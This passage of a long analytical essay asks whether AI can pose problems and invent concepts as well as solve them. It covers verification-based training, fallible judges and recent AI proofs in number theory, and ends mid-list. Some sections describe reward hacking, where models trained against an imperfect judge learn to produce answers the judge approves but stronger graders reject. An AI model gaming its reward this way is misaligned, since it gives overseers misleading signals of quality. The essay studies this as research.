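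Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on novel tasks, but he didn't think the weakness was fundamental. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, even though that code had not appeared in its training data. So it could turn a pattern it had absorbed into an explicit statement, as Euler did with the failed walks. But Euler also needed a new term for his pattern, whereas the model could use an existing programming language.

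### Posing inside solving

Anyone who solves a hard problem has to pose smaller ones along the way. Mathematicians choose lemmas, test special cases and define auxiliary objects that don't appear in the original question. Sometimes they can't prove the original statement directly and have to find a different one to prove.

One example is the claim that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, as in 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The natural way to prove it is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for *n* = 1, and that whenever it holds for some *n* it also holds for *n* + 1.

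1. Suppose that the first *n* odd numbers add up to some square, *k*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, so the new sum is *k*² + 2*n* + 1.
2. The claim doesn't connect *k* with *n*, so nothing guarantees that the new sum is a square. When *n* = 3, for instance, the next odd number is 7. If all we know about the sum so far is that it is a square, it could be 25, and 25 + 7 = 32 is not a square. The proof is stuck.
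3. Replace the claim with a stronger one: the first *n* odd numbers add up to exactly *n*².
4. The new sum is now *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². This is what the stronger claim predicts for *n* + 1. It also holds for *n* = 1, so it holds for every *n*, and the original claim follows.

An attempt to prove by induction that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square fails, because knowing that one sum is a square isn't enough to show that the next one is. The stronger claim that the sum is n² is easier to prove, because induction lets us assume it at each step, which gives us more to work with. But the failed attempt doesn't reveal the stronger claim. Someone has to look at the first few sums, 1, 4 and 9, and guess it, and in a research problem the guess may be most of the work.

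Asvin G. gives an example in which the solver must introduce an idea that isn't in the problem's statement. The problem is whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a plain 64-square board. Trying one arrangement after another is hopeless, but the solver can prove that none works by coloring the squares alternately, as on a chessboard. The missing corners had the same color, so 30 squares of that color remain and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so no arrangement can cover all 62.

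AI systems already do some of this. In spring 2026, an amateur mathematician gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a 60-year-old Erdős problem. According to Physics World, human mathematicians had always started from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. The model found a different approach, which led to a proof of less than a page. If solving hard problems involves this much posing, AI's record in mathematics is some evidence for the premise that conceptual work draws on the same abilities.

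These small acts of posing are weaker evidence than they look, because we can judge them by whether they help solve the original problem. We know that *n*² was a good guess because the induction then works, and that the colors were worth adding because they settle the puzzle. Euler's count was successful in the same way, since it settled the question of the bridges. But that did not show that graphs would be worth studying for their own sake, and no test available to Euler could have shown it.

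A machine may also need fewer concepts than people do. Asvin G. suggests that human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts because people are bad at long calculations, and that a system with more computing power can search more and rely less on concepts. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, he imagined an AI proving it in 10,000 pages of Lean without introducing a single reusable idea, which would solve the problem with very little posing.

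### A difference of kind or of scale

Asvin G. proposes dividing concepts into two kinds. Some only change which of the available moves a solver tries first, as a strong Go program's trained intuition does. Others add moves that weren't available before, as Euler's did. But the examples above seem to fall along a scale rather than into two groups. The odd-number proof uses only the language of the question, the domino proof adds two colors to it, and Euler's count led to a new branch of mathematics.

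Two of his other claims are hard to reconcile with recent results. He claims that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a single problem, so it can't do what Euler did, and that sufficiently complex problems regularly require new language. Together, these claims suggest that AI should have got stuck on many of the most complex problems, but it has now solved several of the most famous ones. One of the claims may be wrong, or the machines may have made up for missing concepts with computation. Examining the proofs should help decide between these explanations.

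If posing problems differs from solving them only in scale, AI systems should get better at posing as they get better at solving, perhaps with a delay. Their proofs of harder problems should contain more new definitions, and mathematicians should start using some of those definitions elsewhere. Systems that choose good lemmas now should later choose good conjectures, and eventually good research programs.

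If posing problems differs in kind from solving them, AI can keep getting better at solving without getting better at posing, and training on more posed problems won't help much. In that case, AI will produce correct proofs, possibly enormous ones, and people will have to supply most of the concepts needed to understand them.

Comments from people in the industry so far fit both the view that posing problems differs from solving them in kind and the view that it differs in scale. In May 2026 François Charton, an engineer at the AI company Axiom Math, told Physics World that theory-building was "completely out of reach right now". In August, after AI had settled several more major problems, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures (Alberto 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). We would expect this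 if the difference were one of kind, but a difference of scale also allows for a delay much longer than three months. Topologists took longer than that to appreciate geometrization, so one of the summer's proofs could contain a good concept that no one has noticed yet.

Posing problems is most plausibly a partly different ability from solving them. It seems to involve many of the same steps, but the feedback is much slower and less reliable. If so, practice at solving problems it is given should make AI better at inventing the concepts a given problem needs, but help it much less with choosing problems. Mathematicians who study the AI proofs would then find useful new definitions in them, but few new questions worth pursuing.

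## The case that AI advances fastest where answers can be checked

Even if posing problems and solving them draw on much the same ability, AI may improve at one much faster than the other, because developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where a program can check its attempts. The AI researcher Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

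Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. Everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Turing's definition of computability would have done badly by these criteria. It picks out the same functions as Church's, so a program that compared the functions would have had no basis for preferring either definition, yet Gödel thought Turing's was far better.

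### How a check trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works roughly like this:

1. The model gets a problem and writes several separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt. In the version that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where and What to Reward?*, the score is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
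3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that above-average attempts become likelier and below-average attempts less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with new problems.

Step 4 follows the policy-gradient formula, which in its basic form is:

∇J = E[(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)]

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is one attempt, and p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces that attempt. R is the attempt's reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward on the same problem, and J is the average reward that the developers want to raise. ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many problems and attempts. Each update makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was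 below.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Many developers also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) does. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two values become roughly 1.73 and −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems the model can already solve some of the time. The formula also doesn't account for why an attempt succeeded, so training strengthens whatever the check rewards.

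### Using the same check during search

A trained model can use the check again while it works on a new problem, by making many attempts and keeping one that passes. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, then 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one solution. A perfect check will find a solution if there is one, whereas without a check someone would have to look for it among nearly 500 wrong answers.

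The check can also guide revisions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with 64 proofs of the same statement and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight reports from its checks, preferably ones that found errors, and has the model rewrite the proof in response. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

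Search may account for more of AI's advantage on checkable tasks than training does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026, compares AI's time horizon on different software engineering tasks. The time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that AI completes half the time. It seemed about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's test suite. The author had expected it to be about four times longer, and explains that an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the work. Performance seems to drop most where the AI can't check its own work, even if its trainers can.

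If that is right, training a model on experts' ratings of past definitions could still leave it much worse off than in mathematics, because it would have nothing as reliable as Lean to check its work on a new definition.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Conceptual work has no perfect check, so developers would have to rely on a fallible judge, either a person or another model. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A perfect checker would pass only those 10. A judge that passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones would pass 9 of the good ideas and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the 108 ideas it passes would be good.

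The judge is still useful because it cuts the number of ideas people have to read from 1,000 to 108 and loses only one good one. But generating more ideas doesn't improve the percentage of good ideas among those the judge accepts. A million ideas would leave 9,000 good ones among 99,000 bad ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that such false positives limit the accuracy of repeated sampling however much computing power is available. In its programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10 once the harm done by wrong programs that passed was counted.

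Judging every idea twice would help a great deal if the judge's mistakes were random, leaving about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones. It wouldn't help if the judge passed the same bad ideas both times. With only one round, the judge would have to pass fewer than 1% of the bad ideas for at least half of the remaining ideas to be good.

Training against such a judge can make matters worse. Suppose the judge approves good ideas nine times out of ten but always approves one kind of bad idea, perhaps one that uses impressive vocabulary. That kind would get a higher average reward than good ideas do. Training would help at first by making the ideas that the judge always rejects rarer, but after enough of it the model would produce only the bad ideas that the judge always approves.

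Something similar happened in practice when Yang and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. During training, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model also graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. On science questions, the score from the stronger model fell 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it.

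*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies models trained to meet a list of criteria, with another model judging whether their answers do. Three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But when other judges compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the better judge. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

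The imaginary judge's error rate of 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions is realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the stronger models on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, and GPT-5 on about 7% of each. Those judges only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, which should be easier than deciding whether a new concept is good.

### Hilton's forecast

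In 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton published *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that AI could take a problem that a human mathematician could solve informally in about ten years and produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. He set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research itself.

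Hilton's main reason was that a computer can check mathematics. Where cheap automatic feedback existed, as in board games and video games, researchers had reached superhuman performance with relatively little effort. Progress in mathematics had also been extremely fast. To go beyond human level, he thought, developers needed sufficient scale and two further things:

- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems would have to cover most of the mathematics that people care about, and increase in difficulty gradually enough for a model to learn from them.
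- **Reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics.** Otherwise a model could learn to exploit flaws in the check, as in the judge example.

He expected other work to lag because progress had been slower where performance was hard to verify. For some valuable tasks, companies would have to collect expensive real-world feedback over long periods, which could easily add two to five years or more. He also noted that AI companies' revenue was only around 0.01% of world GDP. Extending OpenAI's optimistic projections would put it at about 1% by 2033.

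The mathematical half of the forecast has held up well. About a year later, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that "if anything, I was underestimating the pace of progress". That July, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had just received a Fields Medal, told Understanding AI that he expected AI to be "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

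AI may not yet meet Hilton's definition. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, not two, and OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems in its October batch. But a mathematician might also have failed to solve many of the others in ten years of work, in which case the model's failures on them wouldn't count against it.

The claim about broad automation is harder to assess. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives the top scores as of February 2026 on three tests of paid work: 4% on real freelance projects such as web design and video editing, 30% on tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and 74% on tasks from 44 occupations that mostly involve research and writing. Newer models have appeared since. Checkability alone doesn't explain the differences, since human experts judged both the freelance projects, where AI did worst, and the research and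 writing tasks, where it did best.

### Research that people can only think about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims only to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In sciences like biology, people use experiments to test whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new. In mathematics and logic they use formal methods, which for Carlsmith include careful reading by other mathematicians as well as proof-checking software. He calls both biology and mathematics "normal science" because experts in each field have usually agreed on what counts as progress.

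That leaves what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Here people evaluate work by "just thinking about it" and arguing, without seeing the answer afterward. The category depends on how people judge a piece of work, not on how much conceptual thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it by experiment and check its mathematics. Turing's definition is a borderline case, since theorems supported it but couldn't establish it.

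Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating conceptual research pretty weak, because disagreement in conceptual fields is widespread and persistent. He is less sure that the work itself will be harder for AI. He thought the models of 2025 were already decent at philosophy, and he notes that conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow laboratory experiments. He mainly worries that people will struggle to tell when an AI system has done this research well.

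*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" covers several different situations. One reader of that list expects automation to come much sooner for tasks that merely take a lot of time or other resources to verify than for the others. Conceptual work in mathematics is often of this kind. Topologists needed time to see what Thurston's geometrization conjecture was good for, but they came to agree. Developers could train a model on old cases like this, where mathematicians have already reached a verdict. Philosophers still haven't agreed on questions such as what makes an action right, so developers have no such verdict to train a model on.

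### Models that check ordinary prose

Developers may be able to check proofs without formalizing them. A reader commenting on Hilton's forecast guessed that the 2025 olympiad results came from AI systems that could check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Hilton agreed that formalization had probably not driven those results. But he suspected that known answers and reference solutions still mattered, and that developers would run out of these once models went beyond the problems people can solve.

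Shao and colleagues soon showed how such a checker could work. Models trained by rewarding correct final answers tended to accept bad proofs, including their own. So the team had mathematicians grade proofs as sound, slightly flawed or wrong, and trained a model to predict the grades. But this model could give a bad proof the right grade while reporting an error that wasn't there, so they trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real. In the last two rounds of training, the models' combined assessments replaced human graders entirely.

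Lean can also help train a checker that reads only prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs in which every sentence came with a matching line of Lean. Where the Lean code failed, they labeled the sentence and everything after it as wrong, unless another model judged that only the code was at fault. After training on 10,264 proofs labeled this way, a small model marked every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The researchers hope to extend the method to other fields where a machine can check parts of an argument.

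Checkers of this kind still make many mistakes. On the same test, four leading commercial models marked every step correctly in 72% to 80% of proofs, and all four were wrong about the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Some of these may be errors in the labels, since more than 40% of the steps checked after the method had marked them as mathematically wrong were judged sound in an audit. But if the models do tend to make the same mistakes, asking several of them will help much less than if their mistakes were independent.

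Informal proofs are also a favorable case. Mathematicians usually agree eventually about whether a proof works, so a developer can measure how often a checker is wrong and train it to do better. If philosophers disagree about an argument, a developer can train a checker to predict one group's verdict but can't find out whether that group is right. A checker might still catch contradictions or missing steps in philosophical arguments, which would remove some bad work, but a consistent argument can easily rest on a useless definition. A better proof checker also wouldn't help mathematicians decide what to prove, which another commenter on Hilton's forecast considered their main bottleneck.

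### How far skills transfer

Developers might not need a way to check conceptual work if training on checkable tasks also improved it. Yin and colleagues measured a simpler kind of transfer, from mathematics to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. The conversation scores in the table come from AlpacaEval 2, in which another AI model compares responses with a reference model's.

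| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a learned judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields scored only 30.3, so more data of that kind didn't close the gap. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

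Part of this transfer may reflect how little the model could do beforehand. It was a base model, trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and almost any practice at answering questions might help such a model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from a version that had already been trained as an assistant. Practicing on 19,200 mathematics problems with known answers barely changed its score at checking proofs, which went from 48.2% to 48.3%.

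Both experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and neither measured whether a model can produce a good question or definition. The Redwood Research author was trying to automate research projects with much larger models, and he reports a similar pattern from experience. He found that their taste and judgment were quite bad in many domains and were improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. Taste didn't seem to transfer well between domains. He suspected that, outside heavily trained domains, it improves mainly when developers train larger or better models on general text, and he estimated that this kind of progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

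Gradual progress can also go unnoticed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) tested whether 12 models released over three years could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, and scored each program on 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The paper adds that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for any check to rank them. People who now see only useless research ideas from AI may be missing the same kind of improvement.

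This result comes from one task with three attempts per model, and the researcher could write the 14 requirements because the experiment already existed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an unverifiable task will always be unverifiable.

### Commercial pressure and the problem of finding ideas

Companies have a strong incentive to improve AI's conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs a lot of it. Suppose one laboratory measures how long a chemical takes to disappear from the gap between two nerve cells, and another measures how long the cells take to reabsorb it. If both report the result as the reabsorption time, repeating the experiments will confirm both numbers without resolving the contradiction. Someone has to realize that the laboratories measured different things. An AI that couldn't recognize such differences would be a poor biologist, even if it ran many experiments.

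Carlsmith expects economic incentives to push companies to solve many of the problems of evaluating work that is hard to check, since creative product design, business strategy and cancer research all depend on judgments that no simple metric captures. The solutions might also help in fields with less money. How much they would help philosophy is uncertain, because philosophers usually can't test a new idea by experiment, as biologists eventually can.

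One objection to Carlsmith is that being able to verify an idea doesn't mean that a system of roughly human ability will find it. A reliable check lets developers reward every good idea a system produces, and an extremely capable system might produce all the ideas the check would accept. But a system closer to human level, with a realistic amount of training, might never come up with the important ones. Also, if an AI says a theory lacks a particular key concept, people can examine the suggestion, but they have no comparable way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing.

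The training formula makes this objection more precise. If 1% of a model's attempts contain the needed idea, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including it, which gives the training something to reinforce. If only one attempt in a million contains it, the chance is less than 1 in 60,000, and there is almost never anything to reinforce. In mathematics, developers can get around this by starting with easier problems. It isn't obvious what the easier versions of inventing a new concept would be, although reinventing old ones is a possibility.

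The Redwood Research author saw a version of this problem on tasks with good checks. On two large software projects, his AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. When he asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well, they made only as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. They could measure every change, but they weren't good at finding or choosing promising ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

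Carlsmith answers that this difficulty isn't unique to conceptual research. People can test a better design for neural networks once they have it, but they can't be sure an AI will think of it. So if companies learn to get such designs out of AI, they will probably also have learned something about getting other kinds of new ideas. But companies can test thousands of proposed designs and keep the ones that work. To do the same with new definitions of what it means for an AI system to have a goal, they would first have to agree on what makes a definition work.

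## Whether AI proofs contain new mathematical ideas

An AI proof is weak evidence that AI can do conceptual work if it only applies known methods, and much stronger evidence if it contains a new definition or technique that mathematicians go on to use elsewhere. Mathematicians have now studied several of the most famous AI proofs, which helps to show which kind they are.

### Two counterexamples

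The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing has many such pairs. In a 10-by-10 grid, 180 pairs of points are direct neighbors, but 288 pairs are a chess knight's move apart. Shrinking the grid until a knight's move has length 1 therefore gives 288 unit distances. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions than a knight's move, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*.

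Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that power once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model showed that this is false for some exponent above 1.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) explains why people had missed the model's arrangement. The grid construction is so elegant that most mathematicians expected it to be close to the best possible and tried to prove it was. The model's arrangement uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the fractions. An expert in that field who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but such experts had no particular reason to work on this problem.

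The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into several others using only addition and multiplication. In one variable, a polynomial with the same nonzero slope everywhere is a straight line, so it never takes the same value twice. With more variables, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope and measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, different inputs always give different outputs.

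Liu reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map of degree 7 in three variables. Adding more variables and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, though the two-variable case remains open. The new contribution is the example itself, which can be checked by computing the determinant and evaluating the map at two points. Schneier on Security says the hard part was finding the map among a huge number of candidates, which Claude seems to have done by combining learned intuition with a lot of computation.

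### Gowers on what AI is good at

Most of the famous problems AI had solved by early August were settled by examples like these. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, considers whether AI has a special talent for counterexamples. He finds the idea hard even to state, because the logical form of a result doesn't determine whether it is a counterexample. He compares two results:

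∃N ∀n ≥ N ∃p₁, p₂, p₃: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n

∃c > 0 ∀n ∃X, Y: d(X, Y) ≥ cn

Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number *n* is a sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved that for every *n* there are two *n*-dimensional spaces that differ greatly in shape. Both results state that there is a constant such that, for every *n*, certain objects exist. Yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example, because Vinogradov's challenge was to deal with whatever *n* he was given, while Gluskin's was to find the two spaces.

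Gowers thinks people call an object a counterexample when they had good reason to believe the claim it refutes. In August OpenAI's model constructed the first group known not to be "sofic", which roughly means that finite groups can't approximate it. Few experts had strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so Gowers considers the group an example rather than a counterexample.

Gowers doubts that AI has a special talent for proving existence statements, because proving a general statement also involves finding things, such as a stronger claim that makes an induction work. He suggests that AI benefits from knowing a lot of mathematics and from being fast enough to make many failed attempts. If so, it should do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily original ones, until one works. He says experts are often amazed by AI solutions, then realize on closer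 inspection that a suitable person with the right small hint could have found them quite easily.

Human mathematicians may still have an advantage where a search has too many branches. If a proof takes 12 steps and each step offers ten options, there are a trillion possible paths. Someone who can tell at each step that eight of the options are hopeless has only 4,096 paths left. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" for when one is making progress.

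Gowers gives two reasons why AI might be slow to acquire it. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training data contains few examples of directions that people tried and abandoned. And a system that can run a huge search has less need to learn to avoid one. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he was often told that his question had been reduced to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions there was no real progress. He suggests penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

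These are one mathematician's impressions of one model, and Gowers acknowledges that AI might develop a nose within a year or two. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes other coverage for portraying him as a skeptic, although he expects AI to keep improving very quickly.

He also says that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that AI had cleared this hurdle. That problem generalizes the question of how many cards one can lay out in the card game Set without any three of them forming a "set". As the number of features on each card grows, the largest share of the deck that one can lay out this way gets smaller. Mathematicians had shown only that it shrinks slowly, but the 2016 proof showed that it shrinks exponentially. Gowers recalls that the method was completely different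 from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of work followed as people learned what else it could do.

### The zeros of the zeta function

Two days before Gowers published his post, Anthropic announced a result that was neither an example nor a counterexample. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

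According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner contributed little except encouragement.

The proof repairs an argument from 1973, in which Hugh Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with other zeros. His argument works roughly like this:

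1. Let N be the number of zeros up to some height, counting a double zero twice and a triple zero three times.
2. Count the ordered pairs of zeros that are in the same place, including each zero paired with itself. A simple zero gives 1 pair, a double zero 4 and a triple zero 9.
3. Subtract the number of pairs from 2N. A simple zero contributes 2 − 1 = 1 to the result, a double zero 4 − 4 = 0, and a triple zero 6 − 9 = −3. So the result is never larger than the number of simple zeros.
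4. Nobody knows how to count these pairs directly, but Montgomery could calculate a weighted sum over all pairs of zeros, which comes to about 4N/3. Pairs in the same place have weight 1. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no other pair has a negative weight, so at most 4N/3 pairs are in the same place. That leaves at least 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3 simple zeros.

Without the Riemann hypothesis, some zeros might lie off the line, and step 4 would fail because pairs involving them could have negative weights. Other mathematicians had recently shown that the weighted sum is the same without the hypothesis, so only the negative weights remained an obstacle. To deal with them, Claude put the information about the zeros into a large matrix. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair adds one positive and one negative direction to the matrix. Claude proved an inequality for the whole matrix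 that gives the same bound of two thirds, whatever the individual weights are. A better choice of weights raises the bound to 67.2%.

Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple*, credit Enrico Bombieri with noticing in 2000 that the negative directions count the pairs of zeros off the critical line. They know of no earlier work that combines the positive directions and the rank of the matrix with Montgomery's sum. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* quotes the Oxford number theorist James Maynard as saying that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one.

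People could have found the idea, though. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derives the same bound from Bombieri's paper and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. All three were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000, when Bombieri was lecturing on his work and the other two were finishing theirs. Ye concludes that someone could have proved the result then, 26 years before Claude did. Nobody did, even though the people who knew the two papers best were in the same building, so noticing that two tools can be combined can evidently be the hard part of a proof.

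Less than a month after the announcement, Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. He replaced the matrix with a single inequality and used it to prove a result that isn't in Claude's paper: at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. One would expect people to clarify and extend ideas from AI proofs in this way if those proofs contain useful concepts, although Lamzouri stayed close to the original problem.

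### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the result in OpenAI's October release about a strip without zeros. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the critical line is at 1/2. According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the theorem rules out all zeros with real part greater than 7/8, both for the zeta function and for large families of related functions.

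Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Yet researchers who examined the 199-page paper closely found many familiar ideas in it. Keating said it uses things people had "toyed with", perhaps without the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

Others soon began improving the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared six days after the release, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites several more follow-ups from the same month, including an extension by Axiom Math. For one follow-up, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a human author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

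### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude between October 6 and November 16, and the result was the 17-million-line Lean proof. In his announcement, he says that he chose the approach by working out a toy version and then guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

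The approach comes from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points in a set by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it is zero 50 times over at every point, there can be at most 20 points. This repetition is essential to the method, but it depends on taking derivatives. Alpöge compares finding a substitute for derivatives that works with whole numbers to differentiating the numbers themselves.

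The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one repetition. Claude suggested that, for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says Claude surprised him in this way dozens of times. He had mastered little of the mathematics in this part of the argument and warns that his summary of it may make no sense.

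Mathematicians first commented on the proof before anyone had read it. Keating told the Hindustan Times that, at first glance, it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was "a deep conceptual kind of theory-building breakthrough" and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections or techniques, but says nobody knows where.

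Some of that uncertainty has since cleared up. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in absolute value has to be zero. The proof relies on a more elaborate conflict of this kind. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the main mechanism, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on December 2.

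*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three parts:

1. Chains of theta lifts, together with other tools from modern number theory, show that a certain sum over primes can't become too large over long stretches of the number line.
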